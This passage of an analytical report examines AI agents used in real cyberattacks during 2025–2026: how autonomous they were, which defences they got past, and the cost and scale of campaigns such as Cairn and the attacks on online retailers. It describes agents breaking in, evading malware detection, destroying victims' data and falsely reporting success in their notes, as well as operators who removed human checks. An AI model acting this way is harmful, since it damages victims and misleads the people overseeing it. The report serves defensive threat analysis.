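| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Found flaws, got in, moved through networks, sorted stolen data | Chose targets; approved break-ins, the use of stolen logins and the final theft | A handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets | Semi-autonomous |
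| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | Entered one machine, then encrypted and deleted data on another | Started the agent; may have supplied the database password | One victim's data destroyed, with no means of restoring it | Probably autonomous |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Found flaws from patches, wrote exploits and ran them | Set up the system; probably chose the kind of target | Access to some organisations; victims' data on the attackers' server | Autonomous as far as entry, unclear afterwards |

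Each company also qualified its claim in a way that headlines tend to omit, so all three claims can be true. Anthropic described the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and "largely" allows for the approvals. Clark claimed a first only for ransomware, while GTG-1002 was after secrets, not ransom. Vanderlee spoke of the first example that Google itself had identified.

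GTG-1002 is the easiest of the three to grade. Its agents could not begin a break-in until a person agreed, so a person was directing the main stages, however briefly. The approvals were probably more than a formality in 2025, because Claude made things up, which gave the operators a practical reason to check before they agreed. Still, an operator who glances at a page for two minutes and always clicks "approve" is arguably directing nothing, and a group that trusted its agents could have removed the approvals without changing much else in the harness.

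Whether JadePuffer or exploit_agent counts as the first autonomous attack depends on which stage one cares about. The evidence on JadePuffer is strongest for what happened after the agent was inside, where there are timings to the second, and weakest for how it got into the database server. Google explains clearly how exploit_agent gets in but is much less clear about what follows. By the definition used here, JadePuffer has the better claim. It came earlier, it continued all the way to the damage, and the missing password is a gap in the evidence about one stage. Someone who requires the agent to gain all its access itself could reasonably exclude JadePuffer, but would also have to exclude exploit_agent, at least until there is evidence that the AI carried out the theft.

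An attack can be highly autonomous because the task was easy enough for an agent to do with little human help, so autonomy alone doesn't show which AI was more capable. GTG-1002's agents targeted about 30 organisations, some of which presumably had professional defenders, while JadePuffer's agent wrecked a neglected server using well-known techniques.

### Google's successive statements

Google's public position changed quickly over the same year, so reading only one of its statements would give a misleading idea of the others. People have good reason to quote the company, because it both provides a leading AI model and investigates break-ins for other organisations through its subsidiary Mandiant.

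In late April 2026, Sandra Joyce, the head of Google Threat Intelligence, spoke to the trade publication SecurityBrief. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen, though Joyce expected them "very, very soon". Google was seeing AI-assisted attacks, in which attackers consulted an AI system mid-operation, at points where they would once have stopped to do research or ask for help, sometimes for days or weeks.

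On 8 September, Google said it had not observed "fully autonomous attack pipelines" in use against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A China-linked espionage group had been using Gemini to design a harness that would automate the early stages of an intrusion, but was still trying to build it when Google shut down the group's accounts.

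The same September report contained a case that came close. The criminal who ran a team of agents on an organisation's hijacked cloud systems collected thousands of login details in under six hours. SiliconANGLE adds that the agents dealt with technical problems and changed their network addresses without an operator. Google might hold back from calling this fully autonomous because the attacker broke into the cloud systems before putting the agents to work, and gave them prepared instructions for the scanning and collecting. Since a person did the first stage and AI did most of the rest, the attack was semi-autonomous by the grades used here.

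Yet Sysdig had announced JadePuffer more than two months before Google's statement. The two accounts may not conflict. Google's September report covered activity it had tracked in the second quarter, which ended the day before Sysdig published. Google also said only that "we have not observed" such pipelines, which doesn't rule out cases it hadn't seen. The word "pipelines" suggests a system that keeps finding and attacking targets, whereas Sysdig had described one operation against one main victim. Google may also have doubted the Sysdig case, perhaps because of the password, but nothing in the coverage of Google's report indicates that it had taken a view.

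By 16 November, however, Google had identified attackers using such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in ...", as Otto quotes the report. Google called this a critical inflection point and thought it highly likely that attackers would keep using these systems against organisations around the world.

The three statements partly record how fast attackers progressed: not widely seen in April, not seen in September, seen in November. But Joyce's April remark was about attacks on a mass scale, and nothing Google reported about exploit_agent in November establishes mass scale, so the later finding does not contradict the earlier one. The change between September and November is also weaker evidence of attackers' progress than it looks, because Google learned of exploit_agent from a server that its operators had carelessly left open. The system could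 have been running for some time before that, and if the operators had locked the server, Google might have gone on saying, truthfully, that it had never seen such a thing.

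## Which security measures have the attacks got past?

"Getting past security" can mean anything from logging in with a stolen password, which almost anyone can do, to finding a flaw that nobody had noticed before, which has usually taken a rare expert. There is plenty of public evidence of AI being used in the easier attacks and less for the harder ones, so this section takes the measures roughly from weakest to strongest. Human judgement comes last because it has no fixed place in that order. An employee may stop an attack that got past every technical measure, or fall for a fraud that wouldn't have got past any of them.

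### Stolen and reused passwords

A password works for anyone who has it, so attackers value passwords that have been stolen, or that the owner also used on another site whose records leaked. Several of the best-known AI cases involved passwords. GTG-1002's agents tried stolen login details on one machine after another, JadePuffer's agent entered the database server with an administrator's password of unknown origin, and the server behind exploit_agent held scripts for guessing passwords.

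India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, has similarly found attackers' AI agents in business, government and academic settings, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Among other methods, the agents used valid logins and ordinary administrative functions to move deeper into networks, which is hard to spot because it resembles an employee doing a job.

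In most of these cases there is no sign that AI obtained the first password, but it seems to help attackers collect more of them quickly afterwards. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated at a European government agency. Within two hours, the attacker had reached the agency's password hashes (the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords) and the secret values used to generate its extra login codes. The attacker then tried to gain control of the wider network. Investigators suspected an AI agent partly because the attacker's commands formatted their output in a way that suits a program better than a person. This formatting is reasonable evidence of automation, though weaker than JadePuffer's 31-second repair.

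Criminals have a large supply of stolen logins, which now includes logins to AI services. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a campaign called Bissa Scanner, which took such logins from more than 30,000 files that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. The attackers didn't have to get past any security measure to read these files, but using the logins would get them past one.

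### Software that nobody had patched

A patch also gives attackers clues to the flaw it repairs, and exploit_agent works from such clues. Following them up used to take skilled people a lot of slow reading, so attackers had to choose which patches to study. A language model can do much of that reading quickly and cheaply, for many products at once, so a wrong guess wastes little time or money. Google's May report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

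Patching has not sped up to match the attacks. An organisation usually has to test a patch, get approval and wait for a time when it can interrupt the system. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a review by the British security company Sophos, points out that AI can cut an investigation to minutes, but the repair still has to wait for approval and a maintenance window. In two of its examples, attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration, and one in LiteLLM, a program for connecting to AI models, within 36 hours. In June 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA cut its deadline for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days, and cited AI as a reason.

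However, speed alone is poor evidence that attackers used AI, because they have always rushed to attack easily exploited flaws in popular software. They were exploiting the Log4Shell flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, according to Google figures reported by Greig (2026). Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws that were already public. Google is well placed to judge whether AI contributed, but its researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI tools convenient for this.

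Defenders' use of AI may be adding to the problem. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google attributes to AI discovery let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, against 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at sensitive systems. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. Yet attackers are known to have used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

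### What followed the PHP fixes

October 2026 offers a good test of how much AI has helped attackers exploit newly patched flaws. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two serious flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) credits AI with discovering them. Otto reported that most of the hundreds of purported exploits that followed, probably written by AI, did not work.

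In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, dozens of experts told Greig (2026) two days after the fixes that none of the attempts had succeeded. Most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, on systems nobody would run as a real website. A standard protection against memory errors was stopping the rest. The security company VulnCheck had got past that protection in its own research, with considerable effort, but knew of no public exploit that could do so.

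Analysts still had to sort through the useless exploits, and some made mistakes. Sophos announced a successful attack and then withdrew the report. Palo Alto Networks first described the intrusion at the European agency as a PHP2Shell attack, but later said it could not confirm this. Meanwhile, more than 41 million internet services were running affected versions, and only about a million had the fix.

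By 27 October, less than a week after the fixes, researchers had confirmed a first successful attack using the PHP flaws. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reports that the AI company Perplexity had caught it on decoy machines, which protect nothing. Reports of real victims soon followed. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described 24 compromised firewalls and blamed hackers linked to China.

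So with AI, it seems very easy to produce something that looks like an exploit, but much harder to produce one that works against a normally configured server. The failures don't show who or what wrote the exploits that succeeded. They also don't explain the earliest activity. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, days before the patches came out, so those attackers can't have learned of the flaws from the patches.

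### Malware detection

Security programs look for known malicious code and also watch what a program does once it runs. AI can help malware evade the first check by repeatedly changing the malware's code, as the developer of PROMPTFLUX wanted Gemini to do.

Attackers also use AI to pad their code with harmless material. Google Threat Intelligence Group found two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups with suspected links to Russia. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently only to look like ordinary administrative software. CANFAIL's disguise is weaker because AI-written comments in its code mark the parts that do nothing.

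Programs that watch behaviour are harder to get past. Sophos discovered the best-documented attempt in May 2026. An attacker had put a device on a customer's network and was using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and a person reviewed their work between rounds. Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of trial and error to days. The same attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

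The agents claimed in their notes that they had almost complete success against the security products. Sophos's analysts concluded that the evidence did not fully support this. Agents also made false claims in the GTG-1002 and JadePuffer cases, so there is good reason to doubt these notes. But Sophos was judging attacks on a product it sells, and it did find that the attacker used these tools in real intrusions. Most likely, some of the methods worked on some systems, some of the time. This report grades the attack as AI-assisted because the agents prepared the tools and Sophos found no AI inside the malware.

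The malware LAMEHUG is hard to recognise from its code because it gets its commands from a language model while running. But it has to contact an AI service to do this, and Sophos notes that this traffic is one of the few reliable ways to find it.

### Flaws unknown to the maker

A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that has no patch yet. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the first one that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code on a phone) after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web page. Well-known criminal groups had been planning to use it together against many targets.

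The exploit still needed a valid username and password, but it would have removed the main protection against stolen passwords, which are easy to get. Google worked with the tool's makers to close the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they could use the exploit. If so, this zero-day is evidence of what criminals can now develop, but they didn't get past any defence with it.

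Google had high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. Its published evidence comes from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the script.

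The kind of flaw does fit Google's account, though. The developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the program, but it didn't make the program crash or look broken. Conventional scanning tools search for crashes and risky handling of data, so they tend to miss such mistakes. A language model, however, can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended.

A single exploit is little evidence of how common this is, so people often quote Google's monthly counts of zero-days that attackers have used, which averaged 8 in 2025 and 11 in 2026 and reached 22 in August 2026. Otto gives the 11 as the figure for "earlier in 2026", but Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, and Markovic present it as an average for 2026 in data that run to August. If the 11 includes August, the average for January to July was only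 nine or ten, and most of the year's rise came from August.

The same data contain a larger change, which gets less attention:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already public (the difference) | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Attackers' use of already public flaws has nearly tripled, while their use of zero-days has grown by a little over a third. This is why Google said the growth did not come from "a flood of new zero-days".

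AI may not have caused even the increase in zero-days. The count covers every flaw that investigators noticed attackers using, however the attackers found it. It therefore also rises when investigators search harder or get better tools, including AI. One active group with several flaws can change a month's total, so August is hard to interpret by itself. Yearly totals also varied before this increase. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

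The rise still matters. An average of 11 a month comes to about 88 by the end of August, almost as many as in the whole of 2025, and at that rate 2026 will easily pass the record set in 2023. AI plausibly explains part of the rise, since models now find serious flaws for defenders. But by May, Google had publicly tied only one zero-day to criminals' use of AI, and it may have stopped that one.

### Identity checks and human judgement

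Some of the most costly deceptions don't require a break-in. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup joined a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but the call removed those doubts, and the employee sent the fraudsters about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (25 million US dollars). Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

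Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the fake video in advance. Newer fakes can respond to their targets. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* reports Check Point's 2026 assessment, which traces the progress of faked identities from recordings to live imitation to systems that hold a conversation by themselves. Nearly every kind has appeared in a real attack or is for sale on criminal markets. The one notable exception is autonomous interactive video, in which a fake person talks on a video call without a human controlling it.

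The category "in a real attack or for sale" includes some weak evidence, because sellers exaggerate. For example, Sophos saw advertisements for voice bots that make fraudulent calls, with favourable reviews from supposed customers. However, Sophos treats live voice cloning and face-swapping as established in fraud. People are also bad at noticing fakes. In figures that Check Point cites, members of the public recognised AI-generated faces about 30% of the time and trained observers about 41%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

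False identities can also get an attacker hired. North Korea has placed workers in remote jobs at Western companies, where they earn money for the state and gain access to internal systems. KnowBe4, an American company that trains employees to recognise deception, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. AI helped with the disguise, but a real person sat the interviews. KnowBe4's monitoring caught the new employee loading malware onto a company laptop. Sophos reports that North Korean operatives now use deepfakes and AI-generated identities to get these jobs.

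It is hard to say how common faked applicants are. A survey reported in Security Today's *AI Displaces Stolen Credentials as Top Identity Concern* (2026) ranks them second among identity threats, behind misuse of login details, and 40% of respondents reported voice cloning aimed at call centres. But HYPR, the company behind the survey, sells identity checks, and respondents may have counted any suspicious call as a clone.

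Lenders face a similar problem when they check a customer's face against an identity document online. In 2024, the security company Group-IB reported more than 1,100 attempts to pass one Indonesian financial institution's loan checks with AI-altered photographs. The institution presumably stopped many of these attempts, since it was able to count them.

India's warning of November 2026 concerns checks inside organisations. According to The Hacker News, attackers changed business records or approval arrangements at banks, other financial companies and firms that handle payouts, and then used the normal payment process. They did not have to break the payment software, because it pays whoever the approved record names. CERT-In blamed gaps in how organisations verified such changes and reconciled their accounts afterwards.

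CERT-In did not disclose how much money went missing or who took it. India's cybercrime centre, I4C, separately described attacks on financial companies that led to unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. Those attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers. In one campaign, AI agents cut the time between entry and final harm from days to a few hours, which leaves less time for a person to notice a strange payment. It isn't clear from the warning whether an agent or a person worked out which records to change.

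### Are the attacks new in kind?

Sophos concluded that AI lets attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of wholly new types of attack was "limited rather than absent". Check Point Research likewise found the techniques "mostly familiar". The zero-day of May 2026 may seem to contradict these findings, because the flaw was previously unknown.

This case mostly fits Sophos's view, since a new flaw is not a new type of attack. Human attackers have been finding unknown flaws for decades and getting round second login checks for years. If AI found this one, it did an expert's job and produced an exploit that an expert would recognise. The later cases fit Sophos's view too. JadePuffer's agent used years-old flaws, and exploit_agent does with patches what skilled people already did. Sophos's review also judged GTG-1002 to be the closest thing to an autonomous attack on record,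 but those two later cases have made that judgement out of date.

PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones that the security company ESET first identified, is a better candidate for something new. It sends a description of what is on the screen to Gemini, which replies with where to tap next to achieve the attacker's goal. A criminal with remote control of the phone could tap the same buttons, but with PROMPTSPY nobody needs to watch each phone. Whether that makes it a new type of attack or an automated version of an old one is largely a matter of definition. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, and it disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program.

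Knowing which protections still work matters more to a defender than the definition. Familiar attacks are good news to the extent that they can be stopped by familiar remedies, such as prompt patching, a second login check, or a call to a known number before a large payment. But several of these remedies depend on having enough time. An organisation that takes two weeks to install a patch was reasonably safe when attackers needed a month to exploit the flaw, but it has no protection from attackers who need four days, even if their methods are familiar.

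## Has it been done at scale?

AI agents have attacked at scale at least once. In autumn 2026, one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and broke into roughly 100 of them. How much that settles depends on what "scale" means, because people use the word for four different things:

- how many targets an attacker reaches
- how fast the attack goes
- how much each target costs the attacker
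- how many attackers are able to do it

An attack can have one of these without the others. A single campaign, however large, can't show that the ability has spread, because one unusually capable group could have run it.

### The Cairn campaign

The hacker used Cairn, the same open-source harness that Google found an intruder using inside an American aerospace organisation. A user gives Cairn a target and a goal, and its agents record what they find in a shared log and choose what to try next. The user follows their progress on a web page called a panel. In October 2026, many users had left their panels open to anyone who found them. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 open panels that were probably in criminal use. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could read the attackers' instructions and watch their agents at work.

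The busiest operator wrote in Chinese and had 14 panels. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined the operator's preferred tactics. The supply of targets also seems to have been largely automatic. A typical task listed busy shopping sites where software had already checked that customers could place orders. Fagerland thinks the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it later.

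Reuters examined the hacker's Cairn records itself, identified the victims and contacted them. According to its account, reprinted as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the campaign began on 25 September against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the hacker had used about $5,000 worth of AI, apparently a mixture of the Chinese model DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

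Those figures allow some simple sums:

| Measure | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 of 1,200 sites | About 8% |
| Cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | About $4 |
| Cost per breach, failures included | $5,000 ÷ 100 | About $50 |
| Agents' time on the successes alone | 100 × 23 hours | About 2,300 hours |

A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to put in 2,300 hours, but the hacker's agents did it in three weeks. They must have been working on an average of four or five successful attempts at a time, in addition to the failed ones. If the failed attempts also took 23 hours each, the agents were working on an average of about 55 attempts at once.

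An hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of an expert's, because agents can spend much of it on useless attempts. A good human hacker might have found some of these flaws in an afternoon. But even at $10 an hour, 23 hours of human work would cost $230 for each success, not counting the failures. The $50 figure relies on an estimate of the AI bill and leaves out servers and the operator's setup time, so the true cost was somewhat higher. Still, the figure would have to be wrong by a very large factor for people to be cheaper.

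An 8% success rate means that about eleven of every twelve attempts fail, but at $4 per target, an attacker can afford to move on to the next one.

Fagerland told Reuters that the case was evidence of AI agents carrying out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. That would make it autonomous by the grades used here, and the terse instructions support this. But Cairn lets a user add hints to the agents' shared record during an attack, and nobody has published how often this operator did so.

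### What the hacker actually broke into

"More than 100 companies" sounds like more than 100 companies in serious trouble. The replies that Reuters received suggest something more mixed.

Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had reached a standalone site with only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was still investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other victims in the data did not reply. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

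SharkNinja's account is specific and easy to believe, although companies have an interest in playing down a breach, and "no indication" is a weaker statement than "it did not happen". A large company owns many websites, some of them half forgotten, and an agent that only has to get into one will tend to get into one the company neglects. A break-in at a support site is little evidence of whether the agents could have reached the company's payroll or its factories. For a small online shop, though, the website may be nearly the whole business.

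The success count also depends partly on what the agents recorded. In one of Fagerland's examples, Cairn marked its goal as met after the agents had put a web shell on the site of a major American online retailer. That is a real breach, because the intruder can return at will, but it is an early step towards stealing anything. The agents in the GTG-1002 and JadePuffer cases reported things that had not happened, so a few of the 100 recorded successes may be false. It is unlikely that most are, because four companies confirmed or responded to a break-in, a fifth was investigating, and Reuters reported no denials.

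### Other campaigns with many victims

Several other campaigns have reached many victims. Their victim counts are hard to compare directly because the campaigns differ so much in what the attackers achieved and in how much of the work people did themselves.

| Campaign | Targets tried | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion spree, 2025 | Not published | At least 17 organisations robbed of data | Directed Claude throughout |
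| Firewall devices, January–February 2026 | Not published | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | Ran the attack with AI-written plans and tools |
| Login theft from a hijacked cloud system, spring 2026 | Not published | Thousands of login details in under six hours | Broke into the cloud system and gave the agents instructions |
| Online retailers, July–September 2026 | Hundreds | At least 27 companies in six days; 600,000 card records | Typed a few short prompts per target |
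| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | At least 19 organisations | Tests for weaknesses; no confirmed break-ins | Unclear |
| BOSSAI, disclosed November 2026 | Hundreds, in 11 countries | Breaches at universities and emergency services | Built the system and told the agents not to ask |
| Payment companies, November 2026 | 26 | 737,793 card numbers from three companies | Chose the targets; otherwise unclear |

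The extortion spree is the "vibe hacking" case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. Its 17 victims aren't directly comparable with the Cairn campaign's 100, because the extortionist used Claude to go through victims' financial records and decide how much to demand, which goes much deeper into each organisation than planting a web shell. The clearer change in the year between the two is that the human role shrank from steering the attack throughout to writing a few lines at the start.

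#### Six hundred firewalls and weak passwords

The firewall campaign has one of the largest victim counts, though its AI was among the least independent. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who got into more than 600 firewalls between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. A firewall stands between an organisation's network and the internet, and its settings can include passwords for much of that network.

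The attackers looked for firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet, tried commonly reused passwords and got in where there was no second login check. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. They used at least two commercial AI services, mainly to plan and to write programs, so the campaign was AI-assisted. They moved deeper into some victims' networks, copied complete password databases and targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware.

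AWS rates the attackers' own skill as low to medium. When a target had patched its software or closed the obvious ways in, they mostly failed and moved on, and they could not fix an attack that went wrong. Yet AWS thinks work on this scale would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The figure of 600 counts devices, and some groups of devices seem to have belonged to a single organisation.

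#### The online retailers

The campaign against retailers has much better evidence of harm than the one Fagerland found. The Israeli company Gambit Security recovered the server where the attacker kept tools and stolen data, and *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from it. The attacker stole at least 600,000 unexpired card records from just two companies. The attacker also put card-stealing code on the websites of five companies and had some access to systems at a major American airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company.

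Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies (Reuters gave the figure as 25). That is about one in four, three times the rate in the Cairn campaign. The rate is probably higher partly because the attacker had already run a separate AI tool to look for weaknesses in some of the targets, and partly because Sela counts companies compromised "to varying degrees". Some of these counts rest on the attack logs and the agents' own claims, which Sela accepted because the claims that Gambit could check had proved accurate. This is reasonable, but Sela acknowledges that it will let in some errors.

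The "$25 a company" in the title is the cost of trying to break into a company, so it is comparable to the Cairn campaign's $4, not its $50. The $25 figure comes from the attacker's own review of 101 completed scans, which cost $25.46 on average and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. If one in four targets was compromised, each compromise cost roughly $100. This is only a rough guide, because the scans and the 105 projects were separate parts of the operation, but it suggests that Fagerland's estimate is roughly right.

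The attacker was more involved here than in the Cairn campaign, typing 1,951 prompts into one of the harnesses. There were only a few prompts for each target, mostly to start an attack or to choose the next step once the agents were inside. The agents mostly broke in on their own and the attacker directed them afterwards, so the campaign as a whole was semi-autonomous. The limited supervision harmed victims in at least one case, when the agent's routine for removing traces of the attack destroyed the victim's data.

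#### How many agents, and how many victims

The number of agents is a poor measure of an operation's scale. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an operation that TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security arm, found on an exposed server. The 44 agents divided the stages of an attack among themselves. They had tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. There were more agents than known targets, and TrendAI found clearer evidence of testing than of theft.

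One person based in Taiwan ran BOSSAI, according to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, and used only 12 agents to target hundreds of organisations, including banks, universities and military systems. Confirmed breaches were far fewer, but they included medical data. The operator had told the agents not to ask anyone questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their task. They also made frequent mistakes and sometimes produced more material than one person could handle, so reading the results may become the slow part for attackers who automate break-ins.

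A short list of targets can do more damage than a long one. Payment processors, for example, handle cards for many shops at once, so robbing one is a kind of mass attack. In November 2026, an attacker pointed AI agents at 26 payment and affiliate companies at a cost of about $3 each, or less than $80 altogether, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), the original report, counts 737,793 stolen cards and more than four million other stolen records, all from three companies.

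Only about 400,000 of those cards were still valid, and SOCRadar had not seen them on sale. It has only medium confidence that agents, rather than a person, carried out the final extraction. There is stronger evidence that AI helped find the way in than that it took part in the theft.

### What the agents' speed is worth

Agents are fast in two ways, and the login theft that Google reported from a hijacked cloud system shows the more familiar one, fast scanning. Even two thousand logins in six hours would be more than five a minute. Scanning was fast before AI, but someone had to write the software and fix it when it broke, and here the agents did both. SiliconANGLE adds that the agents' traffic came from the hijacked organisation's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

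John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expects criminals to choose "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). If an organisation has no security staff working at night, a six-hour attack could be over before they return in the morning.

The individual agents in the Cairn campaign were slow, since 23 hours is a long time to spend on one website. Their advantage was that they kept going, and that dozens could do so at once. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes another attack from the same month, on the coding platform OpenCode. Its founder said a hacker's AI had been attacking for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some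 cases.

### Mass attacks before AI

Long before language models existed, computer attacks reached far more victims than any campaign in the table above. In January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet, some 75,000 of them, in about ten minutes. In May 2017, the ransomware worm WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. These worms also spread faster than any of the campaigns in the table and cost less per target, because a worm, once released, infects each extra victim at no cost to the attacker.

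But they could not adapt. WannaCry got into every computer through the same flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it could not look for another way into computers that had the patch. The agents in the retailer campaign, by contrast, worked out a route for each company as they went, and Sela found that the routes mostly differed between victims.

Fagerland gave Reuters an example from the Cairn campaign. The agents found no weakness in a big company's main public application, so they searched records for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel with a subtle weakness and, by their own report, got in after hours of trial and error. "It's not script kiddie stuff," said Fagerland, using the slang for novices who run other people's programs. A human expert could have done the same, but experts have usually saved that much effort for targets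 that justified it, whereas these agents applied it to a long list of online shops.

A campaign that adapts to each victim is also harder to stop, because no single fix protects victims who have different weaknesses. By contrast, one patch protected people from WannaCry, and a researcher halted most of its spread by finding an off switch in its code.

TrendAI sees less novelty in the attacks. In remarks quoted by The Hacker News, it compares them to a search for "unlocked doors". Attackers can now try thousands of doors at once, but in its view the weaknesses are the same kinds as before. This fits the firewall campaign very well, since those attackers used much the same simple method everywhere and gave up when it failed. It fits Fagerland's example less well, because the agents there had to discover a less obvious way in before they could try it. Most of the agents' individual techniques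 are old, but no worm chose among them separately for each of a thousand targets, and few gangs had the resources to do so.

Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents which run day and night at a fraction of a human attacker's cost change "the economics of exploitation". A price of $4 a target is high compared with a worm's, but almost nothing compared with the months of work that a tailored attack could take in 2016.

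### How many attackers can do this?

More than a handful of groups can now run such campaigns, but the largest published number counts suspected attack servers rather than successful break-ins. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency centre, and foreign security companies found about 1,000 such servers, online since October. Most held AI tools for testing security, such as Artex, and appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files.

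A thousand servers could belong to far fewer attackers, because one group can run several. The Chinese-speaking operator of the Cairn campaign had 14 panels, and if every group had that many, 1,000 servers would belong to about 70 groups. Some of the servers may also not be used for attacks, since Fagerland found a considerable number of panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers.

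Attackers seem to use separate servers for separate campaigns. A Japanese security company found that one Artex server had been aimed at about 20 Japanese firms, nine of them in the same industry. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) also describes six more AI attack servers that concentrated on Japan, each targeting its own set of industries, such as insurance and finance or education and printing. The attacks could be the work of one organised group with a list of sectors, or of several groups with similar habits.

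The named cases may overlap as well. The same people may well have run the retailer campaign and then, with new machines, the Cairn campaign. In both, the attacker wrote in Chinese, used Cairn with DeepSeek models and targeted online shops. Gambit published its findings on the retailer campaign on 22 September and took steps to have the attacker's servers shut down. The Cairn campaign began three days later.

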